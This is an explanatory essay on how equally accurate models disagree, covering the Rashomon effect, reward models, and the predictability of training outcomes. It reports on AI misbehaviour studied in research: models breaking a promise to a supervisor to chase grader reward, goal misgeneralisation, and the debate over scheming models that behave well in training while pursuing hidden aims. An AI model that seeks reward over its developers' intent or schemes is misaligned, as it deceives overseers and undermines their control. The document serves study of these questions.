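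### Counting conflicting predictions

Models with equal scores can also disagree on ordinary data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within ε of the best model's.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of how much the models in this set disagree. Let h₀ be the best model, S the Rashomon set and n the number of cases. With 1[·] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the measures are

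ambiguity = (1/n)Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n)Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if one model from the set replaced h₀.

Suppose three classifiers, P, Q and R, give yes-or-no answers on ten cases, and each gets eight right.

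| Classifier | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Cases 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Q | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| R | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If P is the model in use, switching to Q changes the answers on cases 1 and 3, and switching to R changes them on cases 1, 2, 4 and 5. The switch to R changes more answers, four out of ten, so the discrepancy is 40 per cent. At least one of the two switches changes the answer on each of the first five cases, so the ambiguity is 50 per cent.

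When two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than the total number of errors they make. Discrepancy is therefore at most 2E + ε, where E is the best model's error rate. In the example, E is 20 per cent and ε is zero, so the discrepancy of 40 per cent is the largest possible. If E were 1 per cent, two equally accurate classifiers could disagree on at most 2 per cent of cases. This limit applies only to data like those used to measure the error, so accurate models can still disagree widely on a stress test.

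Marx and colleagues calculated discrepancy and ambiguity for simple linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They used a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to investigate COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. The best classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Among all classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent. Across eight datasets on crime and pretrial release, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

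These figures are worst cases over every possible linear classifier, so they don't show how often two ordinary training runs would disagree. When the researchers looked only at classifiers that a standard method produced with 1,100 different penalty settings, the figures fell to 7 and 10 per cent. Retraining with different settings can therefore detect multiplicity but can't rule it out.

### What multiplicity means for one person

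For each defendant among the 44 per cent, some other classifier with nearly the same accuracy would give a different prediction, so overall accuracy does little to justify the prediction that person receives. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest its prediction. They also recommend reporting multiplicity alongside test error, so that those responsible can consider giving the favourable prediction to people with ambiguous cases, or not using a model at all.

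Ambiguity also differs between racial groups. In the data on violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies risk scores instead of yes-or-no answers, reports a different pattern for predictions of any new arrest. Ambiguity there was 39 per cent for African Americans, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people. The paper also finds that the result depends on which performance measure defines the set of competing models. An audit that uses one dataset and one measure may therefore miss the group most affected.

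Multiplicity can also be useful, because a developer can choose a fairer or simpler model from many that are almost equally accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that conflicting predictions can be harmful in medicine and law but are not inherently bad.

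Choosing a fairer model doesn't make individual predictions less arbitrary, however. When Marx and colleagues selected classifiers for equal accuracy between racial groups on the ProPublica data, 102 competing models remained within 1 per cent of the best on this criterion too. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that fairness requirements for groups can increase arbitrariness for individuals, and that the people affected tend to regard this as unfair. A developer with a good reason to prefer one model does benefit from having a choice, but an individual may still get a different prediction from another model that meets the same standard.

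### Reward models and language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same human preferences with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

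Part of this spread may be harmless. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all its scores for that question doesn't change any comparison. Disagreement matters when it changes which answer scores higher, and we can't tell whether it does from scores for a single answer.

A small simulation by Banerjee and colleagues shows how reversals can cause harm. A policy, the rule a model uses to choose its answers, has three options and learns from noisy estimates of their rewards. The worst option has the least reliable estimate, so it sometimes looks best. In 39 per cent of 1,000 runs, training on the estimates alone left the policy worse than when it started, choosing at random.

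Reinforcement learning can also leave some behaviour undetermined when the reward is exact. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model with 1.5 billion weights 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle. The reward depended on whether the model solved the puzzle, not on whether it admitted failure, which earlier fine-tuning had taught it to do. Across the runs, the model solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of its failures.

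Differences in rounding alone changed this behaviour. The researchers kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch for computation, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such divisions, the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Five runs with one of these divisions gave identical results, so the procedure was deterministic but extremely sensitive to rounding. Admission rates also varied widely in a model with 7 billion weights, but so did puzzle-solving, so the contrast between them is less clear in that model.

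Feng and colleagues then tested whether the instability was specific to admitting failure. They fine-tuned the model on examples that sometimes contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", with no rule about when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of the phrase ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the variability depends on how firmly training specifies a behaviour, because the phrase was the same in both conditions.

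Some behaviour specified by the training data is stable across random seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models on different mixtures of party-political views. With all three seeds, when one side dominated the mixture, the models favoured that side by more than its share of the data.

### Equal reward and different aims

Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and distinguishes it from disagreement in the answers. It becomes a problem when the different reasons later lead to different answers.

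In the best-known example from reinforcement learning, from 2022, an agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and ran past the coin in levels where it was somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, just as every value of w₂ gives Model A the same loss. Moving the coin in some of the training levels would make the two strategies earn different rewards.

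In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied two aims that are harder to separate. A model can do what its developers intend, or it can do whatever it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) to reward. These aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The models came from two stages of one reinforcement learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

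| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's behaviour depended far more on which preference the documents linked to which party. Its rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before the extra fine-tuning, so most of the gap came from the fall to 9 per cent when the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also measured neutral choices of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. The tendency to follow the grader over another party grew during training, while behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

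The experiment measures how much a model's behaviour changes when fine-tuning changes what the model has learned about its grader. It shows that two models can differ greatly in a way that matching scores would not reveal. However, it compares two stages of the same run, so it doesn't show that separate runs with equal reward end up with different aims. It also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim. Højmark and colleagues note that the evidence for a rise over training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and that the fine-tuning might have had unintended effects.

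### What each remedy can do

Stress tests reveal ambiguity only along the dimensions that someone thought to test. A developer can use them to choose among trained models, but they don't remove the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of their language stress tests, so passing one is weak evidence of passing the others. Each result applies to the trained model that was tested, not to the training procedure, so every retrained model needs testing again.

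*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a way to find ambiguity that new seeds might miss. The method trains several models together and penalises them for relying on the same features, as measured by the angle between the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input. In Model A this gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the exact fits (1, 1) and (1, −1) have perpendicular gradients and incur no penalty. The two fits predict 1 and −1 on (0, 1), which exposes the ambiguity. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that never occur in natural inputs, since disagreement about those would not matter. Teney and colleagues point out that ordinary validation scores can't show which of the resulting models will work best on different data, so choosing between them requires further information.

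Added constraints can supply such information and remove the ambiguity. In the epidemic example, medical data on how long people stay infectious would fix D, and the growth rate would then give β. Constraints need not reduce performance on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, and it predicted as well on that test as a model trained with it. But a wrong constraint also gives a unique answer. Weight decay sets w₂ to 0 in Model A even if the right answer is x₁ + x₂.

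For cases without an explicit rule, Feng and colleagues tested a constraint that penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. Admission rates became much more consistent between runs, although the smaller models solved fewer puzzles. The method preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it helps only if that behaviour was good.

Varied training data remove ambiguity when they include examples on which the competing solutions differ. McCoy and colleagues suggest this approach for BERT, using training sentences that cover more kinds of grammar. It may not rule out reward-seeking, because the grader determines the reward on every training example. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward therefore scores at least as well as one that follows the developers' intentions, and it scores better when the grader makes a mistake.

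An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, reveals ambiguity only where its members disagree. If Model A's starting weights are random, the members will give different predictions on (0, 1). If every run starts from zero, they will all predict 0 there, even though the data don't determine the answer.

Combining the members' answers can improve accuracy. In the ten-case example, a majority vote of P, Q and R gets nine cases right, one more than any of them alone. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may do worse on a stress test than choosing one suitable model. A majority vote of the 100 BERT models would presumably follow the shortcut on most of the swapped sentences, because most of the models do.

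Banerjee and colleagues use an ensemble of reward models more cautiously, by discouraging changes in behaviour where the scores disagree. In their simulation, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39 per cent to 0.15 per cent. The simulation assumes that the estimates are right on average and that their reliability is known. If all the reward models made the same mistake, their scores would agree and the method would offer no protection.

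Abstention means giving no prediction when the models disagree. P, Q and R would abstain on the first five cases and get the other five right. Abstention does not resolve the ambiguity, and it leaves the disputed cases for someone else to decide. It also affects some groups more than others, because the models disagree more often about some groups. In the arrest predictions, ambiguity was 98 per cent among Hispanic people, so a rule that abstained whenever any competing model disagreed would give almost none of them a prediction.

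## What can be predicted about a trained model

The existence of many equally good solutions suggests an argument for thinking that nobody can predict what a trained model will do:

- Many functions meet the specification, meaning that they fit the training data and pass the developer's tests.
- Some of these functions differ on inputs that matter.
- Which function a run returns depends on details that nobody controls or understands.
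- Therefore, the specification does not settle how the trained model behaves.

If the specification leaves those details out, the conclusion follows, but the behaviour may still be predictable. Predictability depends on how probable the solutions are, which we can't learn by counting them. Suppose Model A draws its starting weight w₂ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 instead of 1. The exact fits still form an infinite line, and their predictions on (0, 1) still range over all numbers, but about 95 per cent of runs predict a value between −0.002 and 0.002.

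### Counts and probabilities

Many functions fit the training data of an overparameterised network. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the example of a network learning to add four-digit numbers to show that the number of such functions is a poor guide to how a trained network generalises. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a training set of 992 problems leaves 99,999,008 answers unconstrained, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit it. If every such function were equally likely, a trained network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks trained on these problems do generalise to new ones.

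Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent.

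Turning a count into a probability requires a rule for weighting the cases, and several rules can look equally fair. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how one draws the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

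The starting distribution and the update rule determine how likely training is to produce each possible model. One can calculate these probabilities exactly for linear regression, but for larger networks, volume in weight space is only a rough guide to them.

### The dispute over scheming

Counting arguments matter most in the debate about scheming, which means behaving well in training to serve hidden aims. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out two versions. In the strict version, a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in the "hazy" version, which holds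 that there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope reply that an argument parallel to each version would wrongly predict overfitting. They also object to counting goals at all, because they see a goal as a convenient description of the behaviour that training shapes, not a separate component that training could fill with any content. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a chance to act. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

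Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others defended a corrected argument that counts programs or weight settings instead of functions. Among strings of 100 bits, a 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ strings contain it. Only 2⁷⁰ strings contain a given 30-bit program, fewer by a factor of 1,024. A short general rule for addition therefore appears in more strings than a long table of memorised answers, so the argument no longer predicts overfitting.

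The corrected count could still favour schemers. Suppose honest behaviour takes 60 bits to specify, and a schemer, meaning a planner that behaves well whenever this serves its goal, takes 50, with the remaining bits setting the goal. Schemers then outnumber honest models by 1,024 to 1. If the schemer takes 70 bits instead, honest models outnumber schemers by the same factor. The corrected argument is coherent, but nobody knows these figures for a real network, and training doesn't draw programs at random.

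Besides adding length, scheming takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its pretence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that when a model seeks reward only as a means to a long-term goal, the reasoning that connects the two might never affect behaviour during training. That reasoning could then disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. Defenders of the counting argument answer that a very capable AI could plan and deceive anyway, so its capacity for deception is not an extra assumption.

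The two sides disagree about what to conclude from the video-game agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. An enormous number of strange goals also fit those levels, but the agent learned the intended one. The other side replies that this agent was too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin in every training level, wherever it was, so more varied levels would not expose it.

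A critic of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objects that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any weighting not deliberately built to favor them. The author replies by analogy that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces safe goals as reliably.

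The author still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further they are from how training works. This seems reasonable. A model that behaves well in training could still be scheming, but the number of possible schemers doesn't show that scheming is likely.

### Whether separately trained models become alike

The argument for unpredictability also requires that the functions training returns differ on inputs that matter. Stress tests have found such differences, but the differences might shrink if better models all came to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. A model's representation of an input is the list of internal signals that the input produces. To compare two models, they checked whether inputs with similar representations in one model also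 had similar representations in the other.

More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement.

Later tests give the hypothesis partial support. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated representations from one text model to another without training on matched pairs, which requires the two models to share a good deal of structure. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise some similarity scores. Once they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the same inputs still tended to be neighbours in different models.

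Even models with identical representations can behave differently. In Model A, one can treat the two input components as the representation and w₁ and w₂ as the final layer applied to it. All the exact fits then share one representation but give different outputs on (0, 1). Similarity scores also average over a sample of inputs, so a difference that appears on one input in 10,000 hardly affects them.

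The 100 BERT models trained by McCoy and colleagues started from the same pretrained network but differed widely on one kind of sentence. They all failed on another kind, so convergence can make a mistake predictable without removing it. If representations converge, a developer can expect a new model to resemble existing ones on ordinary inputs, but has less reason to expect this in rare cases.

### One run and many runs

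The distribution of outcomes over many training runs may follow a simple rule, even if a detail that nobody can trace decides how one run ends. Similarly, climate records show how often it rains in Paris at a given time of year, although nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day six months from now.

The best-known rules of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted more than 400 runs with the formula

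L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast the final loss of its GPT-4 model from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

The constants in such a formula are less certain than its forecasts. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitted the formula. The constant 411 became about 2,085, and the exponent 0.28 became about 0.37. But for the same model, the new formula predicts a loss of about 1.97, close to the original forecast. The two versions differ more for much larger models, because the lowest loss they allow is 1.69 in the original and 1.82 in the new version.

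Accurately predicting a model's loss leaves most of its behaviour unpredicted, because the loss is an average over a great deal of text. If a change in behaviour raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005. Jordan's image classifiers also differed in ways that their average accuracy did not show.

### Abilities that some runs learn and others don't

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although the loss falls smoothly. One explanation is that models acquire such an ability at a particular size. Another is that the jump comes from scoring that gives no credit for partial progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose a third explanation, that the probability of a training run learning the ability changes gradually with model size.

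Small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order, were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the runs at many sizes fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. Single-layer models always failed on the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had seen. Successful runs first appeared quite abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another, and their share rose gradually from there.

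A gradual change in the probability of success can look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 0. If the probability of success rises from 45 to 55 per cent as model size increases, the average score rises from 40.5 to 49.5 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. Someone who trains one model at each size will see a jump when a run first succeeds, and with another seed the jump may come at a different size.

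Zhao and colleagues also studied language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Training such models from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they took a pretrained model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

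In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On the test sentences, the correct rule gives 100 per cent accuracy and the shortcut gives 0.

| Task | Model | Results across 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5% of training data from MMLU | 0.5 billion weights | Most near 0% |
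| MMLU, 10% | 0.5 billion weights | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| MMLU, more than 20% | 0.5 billion weights | All around 25% or above |
| MMLU, 10% | 1.5 billion weights | All around 25% or above |
| Forming questions | Three layers | One cluster around 70% |
| Forming questions | Six layers | Most at 100%, some at 0% |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, and the models near 0 had not learned to answer in the required format. The MMLU clusters therefore mainly separate models that learned the format from models that didn't, and learning the format is much simpler than answering correctly. The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, which varies continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. The pretraining loss formed a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs, so forecasting it well would not have revealed the split.

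The larger model learned the format with every seed on MMLU. On question formation, the larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. A more capable model can therefore behave more consistently without being easier to predict from the specification.

### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as those for pretraining, but researchers have begun to predict which behaviours it makes more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses a method in which a language model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those with above-average reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

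Suppose a share π of the answers shows some behaviour, and these answers have mean advantage Ā. Each batch then adds about κη·π·Ā to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Let g be the difference in mean advantage between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. Because advantages average to zero, the two means are g(1 − π) and −gπ. The log-odds of the behaviour, log(π/(1 − π)), therefore rise by about

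2κη·g·π(1 − π)

per batch. If 2κηg stays at 0.1, a behaviour that starts in 10 per cent of answers reaches 50 per cent after about 130 batches, but one that starts in 1 per cent takes about 1,080. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue for studying models before reinforcement learning begins.

The Beam report fitted the constant κη on a single run, then used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, so the predictions account for about 62 per cent of the variance. They are useful for planning but leave considerable uncertainty about any one run. The equation also can't predict which way a behaviour will change if the behaviour doesn't affect the reward, because g is then zero.

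Training runs can produce very different models when the reward is weakly specified and depends on what the model already prefers. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a model with 2 billion weights grade its own answers from 0 to 9 without giving it any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, some spoke like Party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would use such a reward, so the result is weak evidence about the usual spread between runs.

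*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare explanations they had previously debated only in words. The paper's tests on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines support the framework as an account of how a trait's frequency changes.

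The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. A general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a specialised one that works in a single environment.

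| Environments | Steps that reinforce the specialised strategy | General strategy's final weight relative to the specialised one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |

The general strategy gains from every step, while each specialised strategy gains only from steps in its own environment. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even when it started very rare.

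Even if the framework correctly describes observed changes, this prediction may not hold for large commercial training runs. The measurements by Højmark and colleagues don't show whether it does, because they compare stages of a single run, not runs with more and less varied tasks.

Other work supports the idea that the results of reinforcement learning are at least partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

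One can also forecast a training run from its early steps. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single direction in each matrix of weight changes accounts for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. By extrapolating along this direction from a short early period, they kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance and sped up training by up to 2.5 times. These figures are based on test scores, so the extrapolated and fully trained models could still differ in behaviour that the tests do not measure.

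### Inferring one large run from many small ones

A developer who can afford to train a large model only once can still train many small ones. To predict the large model's loss, one run at each of several smaller sizes may be enough, because loss usually varies little between seeds. To predict an ability or trait that only some runs acquire, the developer needs many seeds at each size.

Testing more seeds without seeing a certain fault lowers the upper limit on how often that fault could occur. If none of 10 runs shows the fault, it could still occur in up to 26 per cent of such runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 80 runs shows it, the limit falls to about 3.7 per cent. Both figures apply only to models of the size tested.

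Extending these predictions to a larger model requires an assumption about how the distribution changes with size, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that such an assumption can be wrong. Single-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, so training more of them would have suggested that the ability could not be learned. The three-layer models that formed questions all scored around 70 per cent, so their results could not have been used to predict that some six-layer models would score 100 per cent and others 0.

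Forecasts are more reliable when they are based on runs at several model sizes. Suppose an ability appears in 10, 30 and 60 per cent of runs at three sizes, each double the last. The log-odds rise by about 1.3 with each doubling, and if this continues, the ability will appear in about 85 per cent of runs at the next size. The developer can then plan for success while allowing for failure. The forecast becomes less reliable with every further doubling, and a new cluster could appear that none of the smaller models showed.

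The developer can also repeat only the last stage of training, starting each time from the same large pretrained model. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, and it measures how much the outcome varies at full model size. It misses any variation from pretraining, which D'Amour and colleagues found can affect stress-test results.

Once the large model exists, the developer can test it directly, but forecasts remain useful for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test. If 4 of 80 small runs have a fault that appears only in such situations, and the share stays the same at the larger size, the large model has a 5 per cent chance of having the fault too. Better forecasts of the distribution would make that figure more accurate but would not show whether this particular model has the fault.
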